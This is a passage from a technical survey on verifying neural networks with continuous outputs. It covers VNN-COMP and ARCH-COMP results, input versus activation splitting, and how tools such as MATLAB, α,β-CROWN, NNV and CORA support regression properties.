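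Teams choose their own settings before the organisers publish the final test instances, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They already know the benchmarks by then and can prepare a different method for each one. The team behind the verifier NNV, for example, describes tailoring its approach to the benchmark.

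On each benchmark, a tool collects points for correct answers and loses them for wrong ones. The organisers then normalise the total:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{the tool's points}}{\text{the best tool's points}},$$

with negative totals counted as zero. All benchmarks therefore have the same weight, however many instances they contain. One of the 12 instances in cersyve is worth 8.3 points, while one of the 1,080 in safenlp is worth less than 0.1. Speed earns nothing as long as the answer arrives in time.

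The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the others go into the extended track. α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2026. In the regular track it scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Vibecheck was a new verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, compared with 24 in 2026, and α,β-CROWN scored 1,567 of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

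### Benchmarks sorted by what their outputs mean

Of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, six check bounds on a continuous output and two concern safety or stability certificates for control systems. Eleven test whether a classifier keeps its label. The remaining five are ACAS Xu, an object detector, two synthetic tests of the verifiers, and relusplitter, which makes older problems harder. Classification has a larger share of the instances than of the benchmarks. The eleven classification benchmarks contain 2,305 of the 3,373 instances (68%), and the six continuous-output benchmarks contain 438 (13%).

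The table covers the first eight, plus ACAS Xu and one classification benchmark, dist-shift. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, so the table counts the tools that solved at least one instance. Seven tools took part in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Property | Track, 2025 → 2026 | Tools, 2025 → 2026 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Solved by PyRAT, 2026 |
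|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tllverifybench | 2 | one-sided limit | regular → regular | 7 → 12 | 32 of 32 | 32 |
| linearizenn | 4 | tolerance around a linear function | regular → regular | 7 → 11 | 60 of 60 | 60 |
| cgan | 5 | tolerance on a predicted distance | regular → regular | 6 → 9 | 20 of 21 | 19 |
| nn4sys | 1–308 | error limits, monotonicity | regular → regular | 6 → 8 | 194 of 194 | 163 |
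| ml4acopf | 22–402 | limits on constraint violations | extended → regular | 4 → 8 | 68 of 69 | 40 |
| collins-rul-cnn | 400–800 | tolerance, monotonicity, value limits | regular → regular | 7 → 9 | 62 of 62 | 62 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | safety certificate | regular → regular | 6 → 11 | 12 of 12 | 11 |
| lsnc | 6 | stability certificate | extended → regular | 1 → 4 | 80 of 80 | 8 |
| acasxu | 5 | mostly the order of five scores | regular → regular | 7 → 13 | 186 of 186 | 186 |
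| dist-shift | 792 | label of a digit | regular → regular | 5 → 10 | 72 of 72 | 72 |

The collins-rul-cnn networks are the most conventional regression models of the ten. They use a window of sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Each property requires the estimate to stay stable when a few readings change, to move in the right direction, or to fall within an expected range. The nn4sys networks perform tasks such as predicting where a record is stored in a database. In linearizenn, the output of an aircraft taxiing controller must stay within a band around a linear approximation. The ml4acopf benchmark supplied the power-flow properties in the GenBaB experiment.

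tllverifybench is artificial. Its networks have two inputs and one output, and its properties compare that output with a random number. In cgan, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate must roughly match the request.

The certificates also have continuous outputs, but these aren't used as predictions. For cersyve, a verifier must show that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety constraints, and that the system can't leave the set of states marked as safe. lsnc concerns a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that must fall as a controlled drone settles.

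Input splitting is more practical on dist-shift and collins-rul-cnn than their input counts suggest, because a verifier need not split an input that can't change. In dist-shift, a generative model distorts a fixed image of a digit, and the property covers a range of distortions. If 784 of the 792 inputs are the fixed pixels, only eight vary. The robustness properties in collins-rul-cnn perturb only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs.

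None of the benchmarks requires tools to compute an output range. The competition accepts only yes-or-no answers, so its results can't show which tools are good at finding a maximum.

### Which split the tools use

PyRAT has the clearest rule for choosing what to split. It can split inputs for smaller networks and problems, using a heuristic called ReCIPH to choose each split. For larger ReLU networks, it splits neurons and relies on a graphics processor to compute bounds quickly. This rule was the same in 2025 and 2026 and is consistent with the worst-case counts. CORA splits an input and a neuron in the same step. Agate, an early prototype that entered in 2026, splits only inputs and uses interval arithmetic to compute bounds for each box.

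nnenum and NNV describe sets of possible values with star sets, which are regions defined by linear constraints. Their exact mode cuts such a region in two wherever it straddles a neuron's kink, which amounts to activation splitting.

α,β-CROWN supports both kinds of split, and Kaulen and colleagues note that the clipping method it gained in 2025 works with either. Its competition entry doesn't state which one it used on which benchmark, but in the clipping experiments by Zhou and colleagues it split inputs on acasxu, lsnc and nn4sys. The entries for Vibecheck and NeuralSAT mention splitting or search without specifying what they split.

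The results on lsnc show how little the kind of split can explain by itself. With six inputs and 275 parameters, its network is one of the smallest in the competition, so PyRAT's rule points to input splitting. Yet PyRAT proved none of the 68 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. The time limit averages 27 seconds per instance, and Zhou and colleagues needed millions of subproblems for 40 of these properties even with complete clipping. A tool therefore needs tight bounds and very large batches as well as the right split. (If PyRAT split neurons here, the comparison would look different, but its entry doesn't settle that.)

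The results on tllverifybench are closer to what theory predicts. The networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, which should strongly favour input splitting. PyRAT proved all 20 true properties, NNV proved 8, Agate proved 6 and nnenum proved 3. Agate proved more than nnenum despite using the crudest bounds in the competition, but it had a graphics processor and nnenum didn't, so the comparison is only suggestive.

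### What happens without splitting

The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a baseline that splits neither inputs nor activations. It searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library underlying α,β-CROWN, and stops if they don't prove the property. Comparing the properties it proves with those α,β-CROWN proves gives a rough idea of how many need more than a single bound computation.

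| Benchmark | What the property concerns | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | continuous output | 14 | 59 |
| nn4sys | continuous output | 26 | 194 |
| ml4acopf | continuous output | 17 | 62 |
| cersyve | safety certificate | 0 | 6 |
| acasxu | mostly order of scores | 54 | 139 |
| safenlp | label | 161 | 418 |
| dist-shift | label | 53 | 64 |
| cora | label | 21 | 25 |
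| malbeware | label | 120 | 121 |

On the three continuous-output benchmarks in the table, SuperSimple proved between 13% and 27% of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On the malware classification benchmark (malbeware), it proved all but one. The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the input region. Properties in cersyve cover the whole state space of a control system, and those in linearizenn cover a whole region of the controller's inputs, whereas most classification properties cover small changes to one image. Properties in the text classification benchmark safenlp also cover larger regions, and SuperSimple proved well under half of them.

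The gap is not due to splitting alone. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, and α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes or call a mixed-integer solver. The table leaves out the image benchmarks cifar100, tinyimagenet and vit because their proposers removed the properties that a simple bound could prove. It also leaves out benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues list no SuperSimple result, such as tllverifybench and collins-rul-cnn. Those missing results are more plausibly due to a technical problem than to the lack of splitting, since other tools easily found counterexamples on these benchmarks.

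The ACAS Xu results show that a verifier needs both splitting and good bounds. The first 45 instances in the published timings appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks, which Reluplex could not settle for every network. PyRAT proved each instance in less than three seconds. SuperSimple, which has good bounds but does not split, proved none of them, and Agate, which splits but has poor bounds, proved three.

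### Do tools handle continuous outputs less well?

In both years, more tools solved at least one instance on the continuous-output benchmarks than on the classification benchmarks, which suggests that verifiers don't support regression networks less well than classifiers.

| | Continuous-output benchmarks | Classification benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: number of benchmarks | 6 | 10 |
| 2025: average number of tools with a solved instance, of 7 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
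| 2026: number of benchmarks | 6 | 11 |
| 2026: average number of tools with a solved instance, of 13 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Adding the two certificate benchmarks lowers the continuous-output averages to 5.5 and 9.0, which are still higher than the classification averages. However, the results for the two groups overlap a great deal. Four tools solved at least one lsnc instance in 2026, but only two of them proved anything on it. On the traffic-sign classifier, three tools solved at least one instance and none found a proof.

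The leading tools' success rates follow the same pattern. The next table shows the share of instances each tool solved per benchmark, averaged over the group, with missing results counted as zero.

| Tool, 2026 | Average share solved, six continuous-output benchmarks | Average share solved, eleven classification benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 99% | 87% |
| Vibecheck | 98% | 82% |
| PyRAT | 89% | 67% |
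| NeuralSAT | 85% | 69% |
| NNV | 60% | 46% |
| CORA | 50% | 40% |
| n2v | 50% | 40% |
| nnenum | 43% | 18% |
| Bright | 33% | 45% |
| SuperSimple | 11% | 36% |
| Act | 10% | 35% |

Eight of these eleven tools solved a larger share of the continuous-output problems than of the classification problems. The exceptions were Bright, SuperSimple and Act. For Bright and Act, this was mainly because they entered few continuous-output benchmarks: 3 of a possible 12 between them (25%), compared with 15 of 22 for classification (68%). This is the competition's best evidence of weaker support for continuous outputs, but it concerns two tools still in development or outside the top six. Together, the six tools that entered selectively entered 55% of the possible classification benchmarks and 67% of the continuous-output ones.

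The competition results can't establish whether regression networks are easier to verify, because no two benchmarks have similar networks and regions and differ only in the meaning of the output. Most of the classifiers take images with thousands of pixels, while four of the six continuous-output benchmarks include networks with five inputs or fewer. Proposers also chose how difficult their benchmarks were. For example, α,β-CROWN had taken over 100 seconds or timed out on at least half of the instances in the benchmark for certifiably robust image classifiers.

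### Some caveats about the scores

A high score does not always mean that the tool proved anything. SobolBox samples the input region, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. With few inputs the search usually succeeds, and SobolBox got full marks on linearizenn and tllverifybench in both years. In 2025 it came second on ml4acopf with 54 claimed proofs. The organisers deduct points for a false proof only if some other tool produces a counterexample, so they can't tell a proof from a good guess. For this reason the table of success rates omits SobolBox. (It also omits Agate, which lost thousands of points to a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.)

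A false proof would probably also go unnoticed on vit, a classification benchmark of vision transformers, because its proposers removed most of the instances with known counterexamples. Act claimed proofs for all 200 of the benchmark's properties, while α,β-CROWN claimed proofs for 123. Act's additional proofs may be correct, but it made ten wrong claims elsewhere in the regular track.

The strongest competitors also proposed many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, including nn4sys and lsnc. A co-developer of Vibecheck helped to propose cgan, linearizenn and a large image benchmark. Teams naturally propose problems that their own research has prepared them for. In 2025 α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any result on lsnc. Nothing suggests that anyone biased the rules in their own favor.

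Competition results are hard to use for comparing splits, mainly because the tools differ in almost everything else. PyRAT solved 40 nn4sys instances in 2025 and 163 in 2026 with the same stated splitting rule, but it had also moved from a machine without a graphics processor to one with a graphics processor. The top scores no longer distinguish methods, since α,β-CROWN solved 786 of the 788 instances in the table of ten benchmarks.

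### Controllers inside a feedback loop

ARCH-COMP's category for neural network control systems tests how a controller's output affects the machine it steers. The category ran for the eighth time in 2026, with the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the organisers run every tool on the same hardware but don't rank them, because they want to show the range of existing methods.

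The adaptive cruise control benchmark is typical. A network with five layers of 20 neurons takes the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and other quantities as input, and outputs an acceleration. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the verifier must prove that for every starting state in a given box, the gap stays above 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed for the next five seconds. In another benchmark, a controller must bring a small vehicle into a target region within ten seconds. A third resembles ACAS Xu, with nine networks that score climb and descent advisories, and the advisory with the highest score is chosen.

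The controller in the cruise control benchmark acts every 0.1 seconds, and the verifier must follow 50 decisions in a row, so any overestimate of the possible states at one step carries over into the next. A toy system shows how fast the error can grow. Suppose the state is $x$, the controller outputs $u = -x/2$, and the next state is $x + u$, so the state halves at every step. A verifier that uses only the separate bounds $-r \le x \le r$ and $-r/2 \le u \le r/2$ must allow a next state of up to $1.5r$. If the initial bound is 1, the verifier's bound after ten steps is about 58, while the true bound is about 0.001.

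A verifier for feedback loops therefore needs to know how the output depends on the state, and a range of possible outputs is not enough. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN group, takes linear bounds on the controller from auto_LiRPA and combines them with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error limit, of the physical system. immrax also uses CROWN's linear bounds, and CORA and JuliaReach carry sets called zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes through the network. These were all of the tools in 2026. Only CORA also competed in VNN-COMP under the same name. (immrax treats the controller as acting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so it solves a slightly different problem.)

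CROWN-Reach refines its results by splitting the set of states, which is input splitting. The cruise control benchmark suggests a reason for this choice, since only four of its starting quantities vary (the positions and speeds of the two cars), while each of the controller's 100 neurons takes part in 50 decisions. Activation splitting could therefore face up to 5,000 neuron states in a single run, and the verifier would have to carry the constraint from each split through the physics of every later step. Sasaki and colleagues write that CORA automatically improves its approximations of individual neurons, but none of the four tools' descriptions mentions activation splitting across time steps.

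## What current tools accept for regression networks

The developers of a verifier can adjust it for every benchmark they enter, but other engineers depend on its documented functions and options, which for regression networks can offer much less than the underlying algorithm. For example, MATLAB has had an interface to α,β-CROWN that includes both kinds of split since release R2026a, but MathWorks's function for regression networks has no option for either.

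### Four levels of support

Support for regression networks can mean four things. The example is again the signal $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which saturates at 0 and 1, with $x$ between −1 and 2.

- The tool accepts a limit on the output, such as $f(x) \le 1.2$, and answers proved, violated or unknown.
- The tool returns output bounds, such as −1 and 2, and the user doesn't have to supply a limit.
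- The tool refines those bounds by splitting, until they are tight enough or time runs out.
- The tool returns the optimum with a certified gap, which means an input, the output at that input, and a limit that no input can exceed. If the best output found is 0.98 and the proved limit is 1.01, the true maximum lies between them and the gap is 0.03.

A function can split without returning bounds. Some verifiers split a problem thousands of times and report only the verdict.

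| Function | Accepts an output limit | Returns output bounds | Splits | Returns an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATLAB `estimateNetworkOutputBounds` | no, the user compares | yes | no | no |
| MATLAB `verifyNetworkRobustness` | only through a class label | no | yes, for ONNX and PyTorch files | no |
| auto_LiRPA `compute_bounds` | no, the user compares | yes | no | no |
| α,β-CROWN `verify` | yes | no | yes | no |
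| α,β-CROWN `compute_bounds` | not needed | yes | yes, by default | no |
| α,β-CROWN `minimize` and `maximize` | as a constraint | no | yes | yes, but the gap may take a second call |

### MATLAB's function for regression

The example on MathWorks' R2026b reference page for *estimateNetworkOutputBounds* is a regression network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. Each pixel can change by up to 0.01, and the function returns lower and upper bounds on the angle for each of ten images. MathWorks introduced the function in R2022b for networks in MATLAB's own format and extended it to ONNX and PyTorch files in R2026a.

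The user can choose between CROWN, which computes linear bounds in one pass, and α-CROWN, which also tunes the slopes of the lower lines. For ONNX and PyTorch files, the user can also pass an options object, *outputBoundsOptions*, which dates from R2026a. Its settings belong to auto_LiRPA and include the bounding method, the number of α-CROWN iterations (30 by default), the learning rate and the rule for choosing lower lines. None of them turns on branch and bound or chooses what to split. MathWorks' statement that the object runs "the α,β-CROWN algorithm with custom options" is therefore misleading, because without splits the β multipliers have no constraints to enforce.

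In its guide to the ACAS Xu networks, MathWorks explains that β-CROWN can return exact output bounds if all of a network's nonlinear functions are piecewise linear. However, MATLAB's function for output bounds doesn't let users request exact bounds.

For ONNX and PyTorch files, the function computes the same kinds of bounds as SuperSimple, the VNN-COMP 2026 baseline. SuperSimple proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on three benchmarks with continuous outputs.

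Tuning the slopes can greatly improve results even without splitting. On MathWorks' reference page for the classification function, *verifyNetworkRobustness*, plain CROWN proves robustness for 38 of 500 randomly chosen digit images when each pixel can change by 0.1. α-CROWN proves it for 493 of 500 images from another random draw, in about 257 seconds. The regression function accepts the same α-CROWN options, so it makes sense to try them before splitting. In the page's regression example, however, α-CROWN tunes only the upper bound. A tolerance property needs both bounds, and the classification example shows an "interval" setting that appears to cover both. MathWorks lists ReLU and leaky ReLU as the layers whose bounds α-CROWN tightens, so a network with only tanh activations may gain little from it.

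### MATLAB's function for classifiers

MATLAB's `verifyNetworkRobustness` requires a class label and, for ONNX and PyTorch files, the number of classes. It returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven". For networks in MATLAB's own format, it supports only CROWN and α-CROWN. To use α,β-CROWN, the user has to export the network to ONNX, as in the ACAS Xu guide.

The function then accepts the settings in MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, also introduced in R2026a. The ones that control splitting are:

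| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `GeneralCompleteVerifier` | depends on the chosen algorithm | `"bab"` runs branch and bound, `"skip"` leaves it out |
| `BabBranchingInputSplitEnable` | false | true splits inputs instead of unstable neurons |
| `BabBranchingMethod` | `"kfsb"` | rule for choosing a split |
| `BabBranchingCandidates` | 3 | length of the shortlist for `"kfsb"` and `"fsb"` |
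| `BabBranchingNonlinearSplitMethod` | `"shortcut"` | rule for activations other than ReLU |

If branch and bound runs, it splits neurons unless the user turns on input splitting. The "shortcut" rule appears to be BBPS from GenBaB, since the alternative is called "babsr-like".

Setting `GeneralCompleteVerifier` to `"bab"` explicitly is safest. MathWorks equates the plain "crown" algorithm with an options object that has default values, so creating such an object and turning on input splitting may not be enough to start the search. MathWorks's list of accepted splitting rules omits `"naive"`, which cuts the longest side of the box, although an example on the same page uses it.

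### Splitting the input box by hand

An engineer can add input splitting to `estimateNetworkOutputBounds` with a few lines of code, because the function accepts many boxes in one call and returns separate bounds for each. For the saturating signal, cutting the input interval in half looks like this:

```matlab
edges  = linspace(-1, 2, 3);             % -1, 0.5 and 2
XLower = dlarray(edges(1:end-1), "CB");
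XUpper = dlarray(edges(2:end), "CB");
[YLower, YUpper] = estimateNetworkOutputBounds(net, XLower, XUpper);
lowest  = min(extractdata(YLower));
highest = max(extractdata(YUpper));
```

The smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound are valid for the whole interval, because the boxes together cover it. Calculating the bounds by hand gives:

| Method | Boxes | Output bounds |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | −1 to 2 | −1 and 2 |
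| α-CROWN, best slopes | −1 to 2 | −0.33 and 1.33 |
| CROWN | −1 to 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 and 1 |

A single cut gives the exact range, 0 to 1. (These figures use CROWN's adaptive rule, which gives the lower line a slope of 1 if the upper line's slope exceeds one half, and a slope of 0 otherwise. MathWorks puts the threshold at one, but the upper line of an unstable ReLU is never that steep, so this is probably an error in the documentation.)

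A uniform grid soon becomes too large with several inputs, so it is better to halve only the boxes whose bounds still violate the limit and call the function again on the halves.

MATLAB's function can also help choose the cuts. It can bound all the trial halves in one call, so the engineer can apply the BaBSB rule by Bunel and colleagues with full bounds instead of quick estimates. With five inputs, this takes ten trial boxes per remaining box. The smart branching rule in α,β-CROWN would need fewer calculations, but it uses the coefficients of the linear bound, and the function returns only the final bounds.

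The engineer can run the network at the centre of each box and compare the outputs with the proved bounds to get a certified gap. For the maximum, the gap is the largest upper bound minus the largest output found. In the example, the centres are −0.25 and 1.25, and the outputs there are 0 and 1. These match the proved bounds, so the gap is zero for both the minimum and the maximum. The engineer can stop splitting when the gap is small enough.

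MathWorks's ACAS Xu examples include a precedent for this procedure, an "adaptive mesh" method that MathWorks describes as similar to α,β-CROWN's input splitting. The two methods give the same result on property 6, which requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

MATLAB's documented options don't allow activation splitting by hand. In Python, auto_LiRPA's `compute_bounds` function does, because it accepts user-set limits for the neurons in a layer. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the function uses those limits without recomputing them. To split a neuron with limits −2 and 2, the engineer makes one call with −2 and 0 and another with 0 and 2. The final minimisation over the box doesn't enforce the split unless the engineer also uses β-CROWN's multipliers. auto_LiRPA lists β-CROWN among its supported algorithms, along with GenBaB's version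 for other nonlinear functions. The library can bound a subproblem after a split, but `compute_bounds` has no argument that starts a search.

### Writing a tolerance as a class label

There is another way to use MATLAB's splitting options on a regression network. `verifyNetworkRobustness` only needs scores and the index of the score that should stay highest. To check $|f(x) - y_0| < \tau$, append a linear layer that turns the single output $f(x)$ into three scores:

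$$\big(\,\tau,\quad f(x) - y_0,\quad y_0 - f(x)\,\big).$$

The new layer has weights 0, 1 and −1 and biases $\tau$, $-y_0$ and $y_0$, so the first score is the highest exactly when the tolerance property holds. The engineer exports the extended network to ONNX, sets the label to 1 and the number of classes to 3, and chooses either input splitting or activation splitting. A one-sided limit $f(x) < c$ needs only two scores, $c$ and $f(x)$.

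The added layer shouldn't loosen the bounds if the verifier directly bounds the differences between scores. Subtracting each of the other scores from the first gives $\tau - f(x) + y_0$ and $\tau + f(x) - y_0$, the same two functions that express a tolerance property without classes.

MathWorks doesn't document this use, so it is worth testing first on a function with a known range. With the saturating signal and $y_0 = 0.5$, the result should be "verified" for $\tau = 0.7$ and "violated" for $\tau = 0.4$. The check returns only a verdict, so an engineer who needs the output range has to change the threshold and rerun it, as in the halving procedure for yes-or-no verifiers.

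### α,β-CROWN's Python interface

The Python interface that Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial of May 2026 doesn't need class labels. The user supplies a PyTorch model, names its inputs and outputs, and writes the property as ordinary inequalities. A tolerance property for a model with five inputs would look like this:

```python
x, y = input_vars(5), output_vars(1)
box  = (x >= lower) & (x <= upper)
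band = (y[0] > y0 - tau) & (y[0] < y0 + tau)

solver = ABCrownSolver(model, x, y)
result = solver.verify(constraints=IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x, output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=box, output_constraints=band))
```

The interface accepts only strict inequalities on outputs. `verify` first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then computes bounds without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if neither step settles the property. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

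The input region must be a box, but a property can exclude parts of it. Suppose a forecasting network takes a minimum and a maximum temperature, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and only inputs with $x_1 \le x_2$ make sense. The model can return $x_1 - x_2$ as an extra output, and the user then asks the verifier to prove

$$x_1 - x_2 > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad f(x) < c$$

for every point in the box. Li and colleagues use the same method for stability properties that need to hold only in part of a box.

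The model can also include formulas. The interface supports products, quotients, powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, so the reference value in a tolerance property need not be constant. If a network $f$ should approximate a formula $g$, the model can return $f(x) - g(x)$, and the user bounds that difference.

`compute_bounds` returns output bounds and refines them by branch and bound. By default it runs until a 360-second time limit. The user can shorten this or limit the number of iterations; the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses 30 seconds and 100 iterations. Setting `bab/max_iterations` to 1 turns off the refinement and returns the plain CROWN bound, which is roughly what MATLAB's regression function gives by default.

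auto_LiRPA has a function with the same name that bounds the output once and doesn't split. Someone who moves from auto_LiRPA to α,β-CROWN may therefore wait six minutes for a result that used to take a fraction of a second, although the new bounds are usually much tighter. Both functions can return the coefficients of the linear bounds, which an engineer needs in order to write a splitting rule or to follow a controller over several time steps.

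`minimize` and `maximize` search for the best value of a linear combination of outputs and return it with the input that produces it. They use the optimising version of branch and bound, which tracks a proved limit and the best value found by gradient search. For a nonlinear objective, the user adds the formula to the model as another output.

The method therefore produces a certified gap, and Li and colleagues explain that a small gap certifies the optimum. But the result fields in their examples are `success`, `primal_value` and `x_best`, none of which is the proved limit. If the result object doesn't contain the limit, the user can call `compute_bounds` on the same output and input box to get one, then find the difference between it and `primal_value`. Without this check, a reported optimum is only the best value the solver found before its budget ran out.

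### Which split the Python calls use

All of these functions can split, but the tutorial doesn't make fully clear what they split by default. Li and colleagues describe the last step of `verify` as input splitting and list activation splitting with β-CROWN and GenBaB among the advanced features. MathWorks, however, says that MATLAB's interface to the same verifier splits neurons by default. The Python interface may have different defaults, or the tutorial may be describing the usual choice for control problems, which often have few inputs.

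The default split is unlikely to suit both a network with 400 sensor readings as inputs and one with five inputs, so it is safer to set the split explicitly. In the tutorial, each setting is named by its path in the configuration, as in `bab/timeout`. Judging by the structure of the ACAS Xu settings file, the input splitting switch would be `bab/branching/input_split/enable`.

### The published settings for ACAS Xu

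The developers of α,β-CROWN publish the settings they use for competition benchmarks. The ACAS Xu file comes from their VNN-COMP 2023 configurations, and MathWorks lists its contents next to the MATLAB equivalents. The file turns on input splitting and changes the method if a proof takes too long:

1. The verifier skips the initial attempt without splitting and goes straight to branch and bound.
2. It processes 1,000 boxes at a time, bounds each with plain CROWN, and cuts the longest side of any box that it can't prove.
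3. After 20 seconds, it switches to α-CROWN bounds and smart branching.
4. After 80 seconds, it also starts searching for counterexamples during input splitting.

The α-CROWN stage is also short, with only ten iterations for tuning the slopes. The settings thus favour many quick bounds over a few tight ones, at least at the start. The general counterexample search uses 10,000 random starting points instead of the default 64.

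One setting deals with a weakness of smart branching. If the linear bound has a coefficient of zero for some input, the rule may never cut that input, even if its range causes most of the relaxation error. The file contains a threshold of 0.01 at which the verifier "clamps" the coefficients. If this is a minimum, as seems likely, the score becomes

$$\max(|a_i|,\ 0.01)\,(u_i - l_i).$$

An input that keeps its full range then always has a positive score, while the scores of the other inputs fall as the verifier cuts their ranges. If the coefficients stay bounded, the verifier eventually cuts every range. If all the coefficients are below 0.01, it cuts the widest one.

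These settings also depend on the units of the inputs. MathWorks warns that they suit the VNN-COMP versions of the networks, and its example rescales the inputs before applying the settings. The scaling ranges are 60,261 for the distance to the other aircraft, about 6.28 for each of the two angles, and 1,100 and 1,200 for the speeds. On an unscaled box with these side lengths, the verifier's longest-side rule would halve the distance 14 times and each speed 8 times before splitting an angle. Those 30 cuts along every branch would produce about a billion boxes. After rescaling, all five sides have length 1.

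### Other verifiers

Most other verifiers read properties in the VNN-LIB format, so the format limits which properties an engineer can check with them. A VNN-LIB file describes counterexamples, so the file for a tolerance property states that the output is above $y_0 + \tau$ or below $y_0 - \tau$. By contrast, users of α,β-CROWN's Python interface write the property itself.

According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express properties with linear arithmetic. A limit on the sum of two power outputs, for example, would have needed an extra layer in the network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports linear and nonlinear arithmetic as well as properties that involve several networks. All the benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came in both versions, so tools that didn't support a construct in the new version could fall back on the old one. Tools still differ in which constructs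 they support. The prototype Agate, for instance, couldn't read strict inequalities when it entered the competition, whereas α,β-CROWN's Python interface requires them.

The next table covers six established verifiers. The first five rows are based on the developers' descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues. "Not stated" means the description doesn't specify the point, though a manual or the code may. Marabou didn't compete in 2026, so its row is based on the study by Strong and colleagues, who built an optimiser into it.

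| Tool | Output properties | Input splitting | Activation splitting | Activation functions | Output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | VNN-LIB | not stated | yes, in exact mode | not stated | yes, as exact or enclosing sets |
| CORA | VNN-LIB, feedback loops | yes | yes, in the same step | not stated, but it entered a benchmark with sigmoids | computes an enclosing set |
| PyRAT | VNN-LIB 2.0, including relations between networks | yes, for smaller problems | yes, for larger ReLU networks | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor and others | computes output sets, but access not stated |
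| NeuralSAT | VNN-LIB | not stated | not stated, but likely from its design | not stated | not stated |
| nnenum | VNN-LIB | not stated | yes | ReLU | computes output sets, but access not stated |
| Marabou | limits on outputs | not stated | not stated | ReLU in this study | the optimum, with the added optimiser |

NeuralSAT adapts a search method from logic solvers, which assign true or false to one variable at a time and learn from contradictions. In a ReLU network, the natural variables are the on/off states of the neurons. Ladner and colleagues reproduce a description of NeuralSAT that doesn't explicitly identify these states as its variables.

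NNV's exact mode is useful for regression because it can compute the output range without being given a threshold. It splits the input region into pieces on which the network is linear. Two linear programs per piece then give the smallest and largest values of an output, and the extremes over all pieces give the exact range. The number of pieces can become unmanageable, so NNV starts with enclosing sets and uses the exact mode only where possible. It also has a method based on conformal prediction that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an engineer who needs a proof has to know which method produced a bound.

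NNV and CORA both run in MATLAB, so MATLAB users can get splitting for regression networks without writing it themselves. CORA's refinement depends on a specification, because it repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that might violate that specification. Whether CORA also splits when the user wants only an output range, with no specification to check, is unclear from the description.

Tools also differ in how they treat rounding errors. PyRAT's developers state that its results account for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs. MathWorks warns that rounding errors can, in rare cases, put a network's output outside the computed bounds.

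ModelVerification, a Julia toolbox, lets the user choose the splitting method. According to Intelligent Control Lab's *Branching*, the choices include `Bisect`, which halves the input box, `InputGradSplit`, a gradient-based rule for inputs, and `BaBSR`, which splits ReLUs. The documentation still marks one splitting function for image inputs as "to be implemented". If the input region isn't a box, `Bisect` converts it to one before splitting it. As long as the box encloses the region, a proof remains valid, but the tool may fail to prove a true property because the box contains inputs the engineer never meant to include.

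ModelVerification also records what share of the input region each subproblem covers, but only for input splitting. If time runs out after the tool has proved a tolerance for 97% of the region, the engineer could still restrict the network to those inputs or test the remaining boxes separately. Unfinished subproblems from activation splitting are harder to use this way because they are defined by conditions on neurons rather than by input ranges.

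## Reports from power grids, controllers and physical models

Published applications from 2025 and 2026 show where engineers have bounded a continuous output and what they had to build to do it. They don't show whether input splitting or activation splitting is faster in general, because they don't compare the two on the same problem. They also don't show how often verification fails, since researchers seldom publish attempts that ended without a proof.

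In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) bound how far a network that runs a power grid can violate the grid's limits. Li and colleagues, in their control tutorial, turn questions about stability and safety into bounds on a single number. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) look for sets of states that a controlled machine never leaves. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) study networks that stand in for slow physical simulations in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*.

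| Application | Function to bound | Inputs | Property | Split | What the researchers built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | network with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, plus power equations | 84 to 1,006 | size of the worst violation | activations and other nonlinear steps | a threshold search and a training loss |
| Control tutorial | controller, physics and certificate together | 2 in the main example | sign of a stability or safety condition | inputs | conditions rewritten to suit boxes |
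| Invariant sets | controller with 24 or 128 neurons, physics and an invertible network | 2, 4 or 6 | next state stays in a box | left to α,β-CROWN | the invertible network and its training |
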